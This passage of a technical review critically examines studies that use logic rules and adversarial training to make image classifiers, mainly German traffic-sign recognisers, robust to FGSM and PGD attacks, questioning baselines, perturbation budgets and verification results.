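All these gains are relative to plain training. NeuroShield trains on both clean and attacked images, so the two networks that were also trained on both are fairer baselines. The ratios against those networks are 2.6 for FGSM and 2.1 for PGD.

The ratios also obscure the fact that the rules helped less against PGD than against FGSM. The network trained on FGSM with rules beat its baselines by 16 to 18 points under FGSM, but only by 8 or 9 points under PGD. Some gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is normal because PGD is the stronger attack, but adding rules widened it under every kind of training. The gap grew from 11 to 18 points without adversarial training, from 10 to 20 with FGSM training, and from 5 to 10 with PGD training.

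### A baseline that fails on unaltered images

The comparison with PGD training has a more serious problem. The network trained only on PGD images classified 4.5% of clean images correctly, little better than the 2.3% expected from random guessing among 43 classes. Yet it classified 38.65% of the same images correctly after PGD had altered them. The attack therefore turned wrong answers into right ones for at least 34% of the test images.

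A correctly working attack cannot raise accuracy. Leaving the image unchanged is always within the budget, so every image the network already misclassifies counts as a success for the attacker. Adversarial accuracy should therefore be no higher than 4.5%. PGD is an imperfect search and can occasionally turn a misclassified image into one the network classifies correctly, but it can hardly do so for a third of the test set.

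Sarvestani and colleagues suggest that PGD training with clean images reached only 7.00% clean accuracy because strong adversarial signals distort the network's representation of clean data. This is hard to accept, since the network saw correctly labelled clean images throughout training. Their own method also trained on clean images and PGD examples at the same budget, and it reached 98.5% clean accuracy. If the rules alone caused that difference, their effect on clean accuracy would be far more remarkable than the gain in robustness.

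A fault in the training or evaluation code is more likely. The program may have prepared clean and attacked images differently, for example by clipping the attacked ones to a pixel range that the clean ones did not share. A network trained on the clipped images could then fail on the clean ones. Another possible cause is batch normalisation, a step in ResNet-18 that rescales the numbers inside the network. During testing it uses averages stored during training, which can be badly wrong for a different kind of image. The published results do not show which explanation is right, or whether the fault also lowered the baseline's accuracy under attack.

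The FGSM baselines seem more reliable, with clean accuracies above 96%. The 8 or 9 points that the rules added to FGSM training under PGD attack are therefore better evidence than the 17 points they added to PGD training.

### Adversarial training on the German benchmark in other studies

Other researchers had trained networks on the same signs with PGD years earlier, with much better results. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, wanted networks whose explanations (maps of the pixels that matter most to an answer) stay stable under small changes to the image. For comparison, they trained a network with ordinary PGD adversarial training at a budget of 8/255 and tested it with 40 steps of PGD. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, repeated the comparison with a larger network, trained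 on 7-step PGD at 8/255 and tested with 40 steps.

| Study and training | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroShield, plain | 98.67% | 25.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, plain | 98.57% | 21.05% |
| Singh and colleagues, plain | 99.43% | 19.9% |
| NeuroShield, PGD | 4.5% | 38.65% |
| Chen and colleagues, PGD | 97.59% | 83.24% |
| Singh and colleagues, PGD | 98.36% | 87.49% |
| NeuroShield, PGD with rules | 98.5% | 56.00% |

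The three plain networks scored similarly, which suggests that the attacks were about equally strong. Adversarial training added 62 points in Chen and colleagues' experiment and 68 in Singh and colleagues', but only 13 in NeuroShield's. Even with its rules, NeuroShield scored 27 points lower than Chen and colleagues' network with ordinary adversarial training.

Different networks and training schedules may account for some of this. Singh and colleagues used a WideResNet, which has far more weights than ResNet-18, and NeuroShield's ten passes may be too few for PGD training, because the network has to fit altered versions of every image as well as the original. If so, the rules might still be useful for speeding up training. But the other studies show that PGD training at this budget doesn't have to ruin clean accuracy. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*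 (2019), adversarial training on traffic signs gave a clean accuracy of 98.72% at a budget of 8 colour levels and 96.95% at 16. Clean accuracy dropped sharply only at 32 levels, to 65.63%, still far above 4.5%.

Methods designed mainly to stabilise explanations also did better than NeuroShield. Chen and colleagues used PGD to find small image changes that alter the explanation, and trained the network to keep the explanation stable. Their two versions reached 75.24% and 77.12% under attack on the German signs. Singh and colleagues trained the network so that the pixels supporting the correct class match the visible object, and reached 84.66%. None of these methods uses rules or attribute labels, so NeuroShield's 56.00% is not unusually high for this benchmark.

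### Training at a budget of 0.5

In NeuroShield, Sarvestani and colleagues trained another network with rules and FGSM at a budget of 0.5 instead of about 0.03. Its accuracy was 74.00% under FGSM but 25.00% under PGD. A version trained with PGD at the same budget failed to converge.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every photograph into the same uniform grey. A classifier must then return the same class for all of them, so its true adversarial accuracy can be no higher than the share of the most common class, which is a few per cent. The paper does not state the budget used to test this network. If it was also 0.5, the network's 74.00% accuracy under FGSM means that FGSM missed attacks that exist, and even the 25.00% under PGD is too high to be the true adversarial accuracy. If it was 8/255, the network was no more robust to PGD than the plain network,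 which scored 25.5%, although it looked twice as robust to FGSM.

Both possibilities fit gradient masking. Training on single FGSM steps can produce a network whose gradient is misleading at the original image, so that one large step along it does little harm while several smaller steps still succeed. Sarvestani and colleagues mention this risk in their review of earlier work. FGSM can also be a weak test without masking. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), FGSM at a budget of 0.03 caused only modest losses in three standard networks on the German signs, whereas PGD lowered the accuracy of one of them, AlexNet, by 47.38%.

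### The comparison with transformers

Sarvestani and colleagues trained the network at 0.5 to match the conditions of a rival defence. Manzari et al. (2023), in *Robust Transformer with Locality Inductive Bias and Feature Normalization*, developed LNL, a vision transformer for traffic signs. A transformer divides the image into patches and learns which patches to combine, and LNL adds a preference for neighbouring patches. Its strongest version also uses moment exchange (MoEx), which mixes the average and spread of the internal features of different training images. NeuroShield takes the following accuracies for LNL from that paper:

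| Method | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| LNL, small | 64.5% | 45.7% |
| LNL with MoEx, tiny | 71.3% | 55.4% |
| LNL with MoEx, small | 77.8% | 59.4% |
| NeuroShield, PGD with rules | 65.75% | 56.00% |
| NeuroShield, FGSM with rules at 0.5 | 74.00% | 25.00% |

NeuroShield claims in its conclusion to outperform state-of-the-art transformer defences, but the best version of LNL was more accurate under both attacks. NeuroShield did beat many other transformers. Under PGD, nine transformers without data augmentation had accuracies between 0.4% and 25.3%, and the best of six further results with augmentation, apart from LNL's own, was 44.2%. NeuroShield describes the architecture and data augmentation of all these transformers but does not mention training on attacks. If they were not trained on attacks, they were at a considerable disadvantage, because training on PGD examples usually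 makes a network more resistant to PGD.

The budgets may also differ. According to Sarvestani and colleagues, the LNL study used budgets of up to ε = 1, which they consider an extremely large perturbation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget would let an attacker replace the photograph with any other image, so an accuracy of 77.8% would be implausible. If they run from 0 to 255, the other common scale, a budget of 1 is the smallest possible change. In that case, the LNL networks would have been attacked with one eighth of NeuroShield's usual budget, NeuroShield's 56.00% would be the more impressive result, and the network at 0.5 would serve no purpose in the comparison.

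Sarvestani and colleagues also say that NeuroShield needs less computation than LNL, both in training, where it makes 10 passes through the images instead of 100, and at prediction time. They rate the computation needed for prediction as "low" without measuring it, but the rating is reasonable because the class branch does not use the attribute heads. A car's vision system could leave those heads out and run an ordinary ResNet-18.

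### Why the rules might help adversarial training

To explain the gain, Sarvestani and colleagues argue that adversarial training alone only requires the class output to stay correct on attacked images, so the network can rely on fragile features that have little to do with the sign's appearance. The joint loss is also large when an attacked stop sign is still classified as "stop" but the shape head no longer predicts an octagon. Because the class branch and the attribute heads all depend on the same 512 numbers, correcting this error also changes the features that the class branch uses. On this view, the rules influence which features adversarial training selects and do not create robustness on their own.

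The explanation fits the main pattern in the results, which is that rules did not help alone but helped greatly when combined with adversarial training. It also agrees with the argument that shape and colour provide redundant evidence. Per-class accuracies could test the explanation, since the gain should be largest for signs such as stop signs and smallest for speed limit signs, which share the same shape and colour. NeuroShield reports only averages over all classes.

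However, the mechanism does not require a rule, because ordinary attribute labels on attacked images would also force the shared features to keep the shape and colour recognisable. As the algebra above shows, the joint loss on correctly classified images is exactly the loss for this training, minus part of the class cross-entropy. The explanation therefore supports attribute heads at least as well as it supports logic.

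NeuroShield supports its explanation with a t-SNE plot, which places images with similar features close together in two dimensions. Attacked images lie near their originals for the network with rules and scatter more widely for a baseline ResNet. But the paper does not report adversarial training for the baseline, and this training is also meant to keep attacked images near their originals. The accuracy of the attribute heads under attack, and how often their outputs agree with the predicted class, would be better evidence, but the paper reports neither.

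### Experiments that could separate the causes

NeuroShield adds several things to adversarial training at once: attribute heads, label smoothing among similar signs, a joint loss that limits confidence, and weights that adapt to errors. The table of results only compares all of them with none. A few more networks, each trained with PGD on the same images, could show which part matters:

- **Attribute labels without rules.** The network has the same heads, and each learns from its own cross-entropy. If accuracy is still about 56%, the labels explain the gain.
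- **Label smoothing without attributes.** This would show how much comes from less confident predictions.
- **A shuffled table.** Each class gets the attributes of some other class, so that a stop sign might be blue and triangular. The network has just as much to learn, but the rules are false. If the gain survives, it cannot depend on what the rules say about signs.

All three would need a PGD baseline with normal clean accuracy. Without one, even the largest difference would be difficult to interpret.

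The attacks also need to be stronger and better specified. The paper does not give the number or size of the PGD steps, the loss the attack maximised, or whether it started from several random points. The loss matters because the semantic term is low for any mixture of similar signs, so an attack that maximises NeuroShield's total loss would tend to avoid turning "30" into "80", which may be the easiest mistake to cause. Only the class output counts in the test, so an adaptive attacker should ignore the attributes and directly raise the logit of the most promising wrong class. AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, includes attacks of this kind and one that uses no gradients, so it would also help to detect gradient masking.

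Each accuracy in the paper is a single number without a measure of variation. With 12,630 test images, the random error from the choice of images is below one percentage point, but retraining the same network from different random weights can change its accuracy by much more. Repeated runs matter especially here because two of the eight networks apparently failed on clean images and a third, the PGD version at a budget of 0.5, never converged.

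### Code and later work

The preprint is dated 19 January 2026 and seems to have no journal version or independent replication. A second copy may exist, because an online index lists *NeuroShield* with the same abstract under a record from Crossref, a registry used by journals and some preprint servers. Sarvestani and colleagues state that the complete code is on GitHub, and they offer trained networks and logs on request. Anyone with the trained PGD baseline could check its clean accuracy in minutes and see whether the fault is in training or only in evaluation.

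The later paper *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) suggests another way to use what people know about how signs look. Its method, LAMDA, replaces the attribute table with written descriptions of the signs from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. During training, LAMDA pulls the features of each photograph towards fixed representations of the sign's description and its class name. It uses no adversarial examples. Of the ten methods in the study, only LAMDA improved robustness to every physical attack on every network and dataset, and it raised clean accuracy in seven of eight settings. But NeuroShield's rules made the network less robust to PGD when it was trained without adversarial examples. These results are compatible because physical attacks such as stickers change a sign very differently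 from PGD, and a network can resist one kind of attack and fail against the other.

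## Five differentiable logics compared on German traffic signs

NeuroShield changes too many things at once for its results to show what the rules contribute. Flinkow and colleagues used a simpler design in their comparison of differentiable logics, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in 2025. Their network needs no attribute heads or attribute labels because their rule for traffic signs concerns only the 43 class probabilities. The rule groups signs that belong together without describing their appearance.

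### The group constraint

The rule sorts the 43 German signs into six groups: danger signs, speed limits, mandatory signs, other prohibitory signs, signs that end a restriction, and four unique signs (stop, yield, no entry and priority road). Within each group, the network's probabilities must add up to almost nothing or almost everything. If S is a group's total, the condition is

(S ≤ 0.02) or (S ≥ 0.98)

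The full rule joins six such conditions with "and". It must hold for each photograph and every altered version of it within the perturbation budget, which is 16/255 in the final experiments.

The idea comes from DL2. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) describes the original example, which groups baby, boy, girl, man and woman with the aim of making a network more likely to mistake a man for a boy than for a bicycle. For traffic signs, the corresponding aim is that a network that misreads a speed limit should at least mistake it for another speed limit.

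However, the formula does not mention the correct class. The table shows the formula's result on five predictions for a photograph of a "speed limit 30" sign.

| Prediction | Correct? | Rule satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 for "30", 0.01 for "keep right" | yes | yes |
| 0.99 for "80", 0.01 for "keep right" | no | yes |
| 0.125 for each of the eight speed limits | undecided | yes |
| 0.99 for "keep right", 0.01 for "30" | no | yes |
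| 0.95 for "30", 0.05 for "keep right" | yes | no |

Only correct predictions break the rule. A network that predicted "keep right" with a probability of 0.99 for every photograph would satisfy the rule perfectly but classify only a few per cent of the signs correctly.

The rule is more useful when it holds at every point around an image. A network's outputs change continuously with the pixels, so a group's total cannot fall from 0.98 to 0.02 without passing through the forbidden range between them. If the network gives the speed limits a total of 0.99 on the original photograph, and no altered version within the budget breaks the rule, then none of those versions can move the sign into another group. If the network confidently classifies a nearby image as "keep right", some image between it and the original must break the rule.

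Even then, the protection covers only the group. An attacker can still change the prediction from 30 to 80. Because the unique signs share a group, an attacker can also change "stop" to "priority road", which tells the driver that other traffic has to give way.

### Training on the worst violation

In ordinary adversarial training, PGD looks for the nearby image with the highest cross-entropy. Here it looks for the one with the highest rule loss:

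x* = arg max over x′ within ε of x of L_rule(x′)

The training program then minimises

λ₁ · cross-entropy(x, y) + λ₂ · L_rule(x*)

The cross-entropy uses the original photograph x and its label y, while the rule loss uses the altered image x*. The network therefore learns only that its probabilities for x* should fall clearly into one group, not which label is correct.

This can train the network towards the wrong group. In DL2, where "or" is multiplication, the loss for one group is

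max(S − 0.02, 0) × max(0.98 − S, 0)

Between the two thresholds, its derivative is 1 − 2S, so training raises a group's total if it is above 0.5 and lowers it if it is below. Suppose an attack on a speed limit sign leaves the speed limit group with a total of 0.4 and the mandatory sign group with 0.6. The rule loss then lowers the correct group's total and raises the wrong group's. Cross-entropy opposes this only indirectly, through what the network learns from the original photograph.

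The fuzzy logics behave differently because Flinkow and colleagues gave them another translation of "x is at most y", with a degree of truth of

1 − max(x − y, 0) / (|x| + |y|)

Dividing by the size of the numbers makes a total of 0.4 count as much closer to 0.98 than to 0.02. Under the Gödel logic, a total becomes closer to 0.98 at 0.14 instead of 0.5. In the same example, the Gödel loss first raises the total probability of the speed-limit signs, because that group violates the rule most. Once their total passes 0.5, the mandatory signs violate it most, and the loss raises their total instead. The two groups can get stuck near an even split, which breaks the rule.

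Flinkow and colleagues made two changes to their earlier experiments. First, they added a PGD search. They had previously applied rules only to images in the training set, which may not have contained enough violations to learn from. They now use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with 20 to 40 steps and 3 to 70 random restarts during training and twice as many steps in testing.

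The second change was to set the weights λ₁ and λ₂ with GradNorm instead of a grid search, which was slow and could leave some logics with worse weights than others. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2023) had found that the balance between the two losses was very influential and hard to tune. GradNorm treats the weights as learnable and penalises any imbalance that makes one loss's gradient too large or too small. One setting remains, which determines how strongly GradNorm enforces this balance.

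### Results on the traffic signs

The network is convolutional, with an added module that can shift, scale and rotate the image before classification. The baseline is the same network trained without a rule.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Rule satisfied, random changes | Rule satisfied, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98.66% | 96.64% | 63.61% |
| DL2 | 98.27% | 98.77% | 88.61% |
| Gödel | 98.32% | 98.85% | 93.58% |
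| Łukasiewicz | 98.05% | 98.95% | 94.21% |
| Reichenbach (product) | 98.27% | 98.87% | 92.77% |
| Yager | 98.23% | 99.15% | 93.08% |

All five logics raised rule satisfaction under attack by at least 25 percentage points, and none lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.61 points. Unlike the CIFAR-10 rules about cats and dogs, the group constraint contains no implication, so the network could not satisfy it by weakening a premise.

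The table does not include adversarial accuracy. The first column is for unaltered photographs, and the last counts images on which the attack found no violation, regardless of the class the network predicted. We therefore can't tell from the table whether these networks resist attacks on the predicted class better than the baseline. An ordinary PGD attack on the class output would have been enough to measure this.

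The comparison also favors the rule-trained networks, because they were trained on attacked images and the baseline was not. Ordinary adversarial training trains a network to stay confident in the correct class under attack, which would satisfy the group constraint too. The table includes no such network, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from grouping the signs and how much from training on attacked images.

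The satisfaction rates under attack may also be too high. With all five logics, the loss is flat wherever the rule holds, so PGD has no direction to follow from such a point. In the rule-trained networks, about 99% of random changes satisfied the rule, so most random restarts began where the loss was flat. PGD still found violations for more than a third of the images in the baseline network. But in the group's later experiment with clothes, the search missed many violations because DL2's loss was flat.

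The ranking of the logics is even less certain. The four fuzzy logics are within 1.5 points of one another, and each has only one result, taken from whichever of the last five passes had the highest value of accuracy multiplied by rule satisfaction on the test images. Gödel logic's 0.8-point lead over product logic agrees with RLDL's results but is too small to confirm them.

### An earlier poster with much lower accuracy

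A 2024 poster by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, *Differentiable Logics for Machine Learning*, shows a very different result for the same rule:

| Training | Rule satisfied | Clean accuracy | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 99.39% | 34.76% | 22.0 points |
| Yager | 90.06% | 33.44% | 23.3 points |
| DL2 | 84.12% | 31.92% | 24.8 points |
| Reichenbach | 79.76% | 28.00% | 28.7 points |
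| Łukasiewicz | 74.54% | 34.13% | 22.6 points |
| Baseline | 22.15% | 56.73% | none |

In *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*, a paper for a November 2024 doctoral symposium, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan repeated these figures and called Gödel's success surprising. In the final paper, Łukasiewicz went from last among the logics to first.

The poster's baseline reached only 56.73% accuracy, probably because the network was undertrained, though the poster gives no reason. The final paper used batches of 1,024 to 4,096 images. With the largest batches, 50 passes through about 39,000 training photographs amount to about 500 weight updates, which may be too few at a low learning rate. The dataset cannot explain the low accuracy, since another experiment on the same poster has a baseline of 94.68% on German signs. The poster's perturbation budget of 0.6, about ten times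 the final one, cannot explain it either, because the baseline was trained without any attack and its accuracy was measured on unaltered images.

The budget could explain why the rules lowered accuracy by a further 22 to 29 points. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this budget, like NeuroShield's 0.5, lets an attacker turn every photograph into the same grey image. A network that satisfied the rule everywhere within that budget would have to put every sign in the same group as the grey image, and therefore in the same group as every other sign, so satisfying the rule would directly conflict with accuracy. If the program rescaled the pixel values first, as many do, the same budget would allow a smaller change and the conflict would be weaker.

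### Digits, clothes, animals and a drone

On other images, the rules often lower accuracy more than they do on the signs. Under one rule, standard robustness, no class probability may change by more than a fixed amount when the image changes within the budget. Flinkow and colleagues set that amount at 0.1 and tested the rule on handwritten digits (MNIST) with a budget of 0.4 and on small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) with a budget of 0.2. The rule contains no "and" or "or", so all the fuzzy logics give the same loss.

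| Images | Training | Clean accuracy | Rule satisfied under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Baseline | 99.17% | 0.02% |
| Digits | DL2 | 92.97% | 80.82% |
| Digits | Fuzzy logic | 91.02% | 93.47% |
| Clothes | Baseline | 89.79% | 0.02% |
| Clothes | DL2 | 79.22% | 58.14% |
| Clothes | Fuzzy logic | 75.23% | 86.89% |

Standard robustness compares a network's output on a slightly altered image with its output on the original, so a network can satisfy it while misclassifying both. A network that gave every digit a probability of 0.1 on every image would also satisfy it. Flinkow and colleagues chose this version because cross-entropy already penalises wrong answers.

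The rule about even and odd digits produced similar vagueness. It applies only when the even digits, or the odd ones, have a total probability of at least 0.6. After training with the Gödel logic, the even total was too low on 94.45% of images and the odd total on 94.96%. Both must therefore have been too low on at least 89% of images, which means each total was between 0.4 and 0.6. The network still classified 91.66% of the digits correctly. It satisfied the rule on 89.47% of images under attack, mostly because the rule did not apply.

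On CIFAR-10, the Reichenbach network had learned to avoid the premise "cat", but under attack it satisfied the rules on only 13.3% of images, compared with 37.0% for the baseline, presumably because an attacker only needs to raise the probability of "cat" above 0.1 again. The Łukasiewicz network satisfied the rules on 97.1% of images under attack, but its accuracy had collapsed too.

Flinkow and colleagues later extended the method to rules about ranges of sensor readings and tested it on the controller of a simulated gliding drone. One rule required the drone to pitch up when it is just above its intended path, moving fast and pitching down quickly. The baseline broke this rule in every test. With DL2, the controller satisfied it in 95.31% of cases under attack, but its typical error grew from about 3% to 10% of the output's range.

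### Theory did not predict the winner

Before training any classifiers, Flinkow and colleagues compared the logics on three theoretical properties. One was shadow-lifting, meaning that a conjunction becomes truer whenever either part does. Of the five logics in the traffic-sign test, only DL2 and the product logic have this property, and they ranked fifth and fourth on rule satisfaction under attack.

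Another property was consistency, the average truth value of statements that are always true in classical logic. For "P or not P", the Łukasiewicz logic always gives 1. The Gödel logic gives the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the truth value of P, and this averages 0.75 over all values of p. Across 22 such statements, Łukasiewicz had the highest average (0.93) and Gödel the lowest (0.60). On the traffic signs, these two logics took first and second place.

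The remaining property is that an implication should raise the conclusion when the premise is likely and lower the premise when the conclusion is unlikely. Only the Reichenbach implication closely follows both patterns, yet it had the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10. Flinkow and colleagues preferred strong derivatives to any of these properties. They also suggested that researchers ask which properties each kind of rule needs instead of looking for one best logic.

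In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues gave shadow-lifting more credit, reporting that logics with this property did better than fuzzy logics. The product is an exception, since it has the property but did no better than the other fuzzy logics. They also acknowledge that the range of values a logic uses may explain part of the difference.

### How much a verifier could confirm

An attack that finds no violation does not prove that none exists, so Flinkow and colleagues used a formal verifier called Marabou in the 2024 experiments. They could not use it on the group constraint because it did not support softmax for this purpose. Marabou also becomes very slow on large networks.

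They used handwritten digits and a very small network instead. The rule required the correct digit's logit to stay at or above 3. They trained at a budget of 0.4 and checked 500 test images at several budgets, with a limit of 30 seconds per image. The table counts only the images for which Marabou finished in time.

| Budget | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 195 of 391 | 495 of 496 | 498 of 499 |
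| 0.2 | 3 of 444 | 384 of 413 | 368 of 397 |
| 0.3 | 0 of 500 | 183 of 331 | 157 of 301 |
| 0.4 | 0 of 500 | 73 of 356 | 27 of 293 |

Training with the rule clearly helped, but PGD greatly overstated the result. At the training budget, PGD found no violation in any image for either logic, while Marabou proved the rule for only 21% of the decided images with DL2 and 9% with fuzzy logic. Even a proof would not guarantee the right answer, because a network that gives the correct digit a logit of 5 and another digit a logit of 9 satisfies the rule but returns the wrong digit.

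The group then developed smoother logics whose gradients do not vanish. *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, a 2025 poster by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, tested an early version on photographs of dice. The network had to predict which three faces were visible, and the rule forbade it to predict two opposite faces. For perturbations of up to 16/255, the verifier Marabou confirmed the rule for all 66 images it decided when the network was trained with the new logic, and for none when it was trained with DL2, Gödel or Reichenbach.

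Later results were not as good. In their study of quantitative linear logic, Flinkow and colleagues trained each network five times, at a budget of only 4/255, and tested it on 68 photographs of dice. They also added a stricter rule, which requires the network to predict exactly one face from each opposite pair. A network that predicts no faces satisfies the first rule but not the second. The table gives the average share of images for which Marabou confirmed each rule. Varnai and Dimarogonas adapted STL from a logic for signals that change over time. STL and quantitative linear logic both use a smoothness parameter of 5.

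| Training | Never both opposite faces | Exactly one of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| DL2 | 13.5% | 3.2% |
| Gödel | 12.4% | 2.9% |
| Łukasiewicz | 12.4% | 5.9% |
| Product | 12.9% | 3.4% |
| Yager | 11.8% | 3.4% |
| STL | 73.5% | 10.6% |
| Quantitative linear logic | 69.7% | 14.7% |

On the first rule, the new logic's best setting reached 82.9%, about the same as STL's best (82.4%). Gödel and Łukasiewicz have the same reported scores as the baseline, and the same average clean accuracies, so their rule losses probably had almost no effect on training. On the stricter rule, no logic reached 15%, and DL2 and the fuzzy logics did worse than training without a rule. Results also varied widely between runs. The new logic's 14.7% has a standard deviation of 10.3 points, and its 46.0% on the digit rule from the same study has a standard deviation of 23.2 points.

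The clothing rule in that study, which keeps garments and footwear apart, is the verified rule most similar to the traffic-sign groups. The networks for which Marabou verified it on 97.4% of images classified only 84.4% of unaltered test images correctly. If the verified sample is typical of the test set, then on at least 11 to 13% of images the networks provably satisfy the rule but still predict the wrong item, such as a coat instead of a shirt.

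## Logic constraints on animals and everyday objects

RLDL and NeuroShield use their rules only during training. *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) had already used a single set of rules both in a training loss and at test time, to reject images whose predictions contradict each other.

### Many labels for one photograph

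A multi-label classifier decides separately whether each label applies, so it can label one photograph "zebra", "mammal" and "animal with black stripes". The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts each label's logit z into a probability on its own. Unlike softmax outputs, sigmoid outputs can all be low at once, so the classifier can reject every label.

Melacci and colleagues tested three sets of photographs, each with its own kind of rule:

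| Images | Labels | Training images | Labels available | Typical rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS | 7 animals, 26 properties | 5,808 | 3% | flies and lays eggs → bird |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 classes, 20 superclasses | 40,000 | 30% | trout → fish |
| PASCAL-Part | 20 objects, 44 parts | 7,072 | 9% | motorbike → wheel or headlight or handlebar or saddle |

The experiments deliberately used few labels. In every dataset, 70% of the training images had none. The labelled images in ANIMALS also lacked 90% of their labels, and those in PASCAL-Part lacked 70%.

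### What a rule teaches on an unlabelled image

The rules become losses through the product logic. For "flies and lays eggs → bird", the loss is

fly × eggs × (1 − bird)

Suppose the network gives an unlabelled photograph 0.9 for "flies", 0.8 for "lays eggs" and 0.3 for "bird". The loss is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. Training raises "bird" with a gradient of magnitude 0.72 and lowers "flies" and "lays eggs" with gradients of magnitude 0.56 and 0.63. The rule thus corrects the network without a label, but labelled images are needed to determine which of the three outputs was wrong.

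The full training loss is the usual classification loss on the known labels plus λ times the average rule loss over all images, labelled or not. Melacci and colleagues point out that such rules add information only when labels are missing, because a complete set of labels, such as RLDL's, already contains every relationship between them.

A network could satisfy every implication by giving all labels a probability of zero. The rule sets therefore also require at least one main class to apply (an animal in ANIMALS, an object in PASCAL-Part), and this requirement has ten times the weight of the other rules.

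The network was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of NeuroShield's network, already trained on the large ImageNet collection. One version retrained only the last layer. The other, the fine-tuned version, also retrained the last convolutional layer. For the fine-tuned network, the rule loss raised the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the network finds, as follows:

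| Images | Without rules | With rule loss |
|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.3% | 64.0% |
| PASCAL-Part | 69.1% | 71.0% |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the 100 main classes rose only from 60.5% to 61.6%, so much of the gain came from the superclasses. The ANIMALS photographs come from ImageNet, so the network had probably already been trained on most of these animals. That would explain how it scored 98.6% with 3% of the labels.

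The baseline learned nothing from the unlabelled images, because without rules no part of its loss applies to them. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the rules from the effect of training on more than three times as many images. Melacci and colleagues cite several methods that use unlabelled images to improve robustness without rules, but they did not test any of them.

### Why an attack may break the rules

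Training enforces the rules only on the training images. A small made-up network shows what can happen elsewhere. It has two outputs, "cat" and "animal", and three input features. The feature s stands for what a person sees in the picture: 1 for a cat and −1 for a motorbike. The features u and v are faint patterns that never occur in ordinary photographs, so both are 0 in every training image. After training, the logits are

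cat: 4s + 6u

animal: 4s − 2u + 6v

Training determined the weights of s. It never changed the weights of u and v, because the gradient for a weight in the first layer is proportional to its input, and these inputs were always 0. Those weights keep their random starting values. The rule "cat implies animal" has the loss cat × (1 − animal):

| Image | s | u | v | Cat | Animal | Rule loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
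| Ordinary cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary motorbike | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Motorbike, attack on "cat" only | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Motorbike, attack on both outputs | −1 | 1 | 4/3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

The attacker can't change s, because that would make the picture look like a cat. Adding u makes the classifier answer "cat" but not "animal", so a program that rejects images with a rule loss above 0.2 would catch it. An attacker who knows the rule also adds v, which keeps the loss below 0.2 but increases the length of the perturbation from 1 to 1.67.

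The protection depends partly on luck. If the random weight of u for "animal" had also been 6, the first attack would have raised both outputs, and the rule loss would have been only 0.10. Melacci and colleagues call outputs strongly paired when they satisfy the rules about as well near the training images as on them. An attack on strongly paired outputs causes no rule violation to detect, and such pairing seems likely wherever two outputs depend on the same features.

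*On the Two-fold Role of Logic Constraints in Deep Learning* (Ciravegna, 2022) gives the same reason for expecting attacks to break rules. It also uses broken rules to choose which unlabelled images a person should label next. This works because a broken rule often indicates an ordinary mistake, but such mistakes also cause false alarms when broken rules are used to detect attacks.

### Rejection and how to score it

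At test time, the program computes the rule loss for each image and rejects the image if the loss exceeds a threshold τ. Melacci and colleagues chose τ on ordinary validation images, allowing the program to reject up to about 10% of them. The check needs no extra training if the network already predicts all the labels in the rules.

The main comparison treated ANIMALS and CIFAR-100 as ordinary single-label problems. The user sees only the main class, and the program uses the properties or superclasses internally for the check. Rejecting an image counted as a success if it was an adversarial example and as a mistake if it was an ordinary photograph. A program that rejected everything would score 100% under attack and 0% without one, so the two scores have to be read together.

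The perturbation budgets also differ from those in the traffic-sign studies because they limit the overall length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) instead of the change to each pixel value. The CIFAR-100 budget was 0.03, which changes each value by about a seventh of one colour level when spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 image. An attack that uses the full budget of 8/255 on every value has a length of 1.74, almost 60 times as much. The budget for ANIMALS, which has larger photographs, was 0.5. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about robustness to PGD at the budgets used for NeuroShield.

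### The gain from the loss and the gain from rejection

Melacci and colleagues ran five attacks. Four came from the AutoAttack suite: two versions of Auto-PGD (APGD-CE and APGD-T), one that searches for the nearest image beyond a class boundary (FAB-T), and one that uses no gradients (Square). They designed the fifth themselves to take the rules into account. The table gives the fine-tuned network's lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks. In the transfer column, the attacker used a substitute network trained on different images. In the last column, the attacker had the fine-tuned network's weights.

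| Images | Defence | Clean | Transfer | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS | None | 98.6% | 47.2% | 12.9% |
| ANIMALS | Rule loss | 99.1% | 57.5% | 18.0% |
| ANIMALS | Rejection | 92.7% | 66.9% | 36.8% |
| ANIMALS | Rule loss and rejection | 93.2% | 82.2% | 60.7% |
| ANIMALS | Neural rejection | 98.6% | 79.2% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 59.4% | 48.4% | 26.0% |
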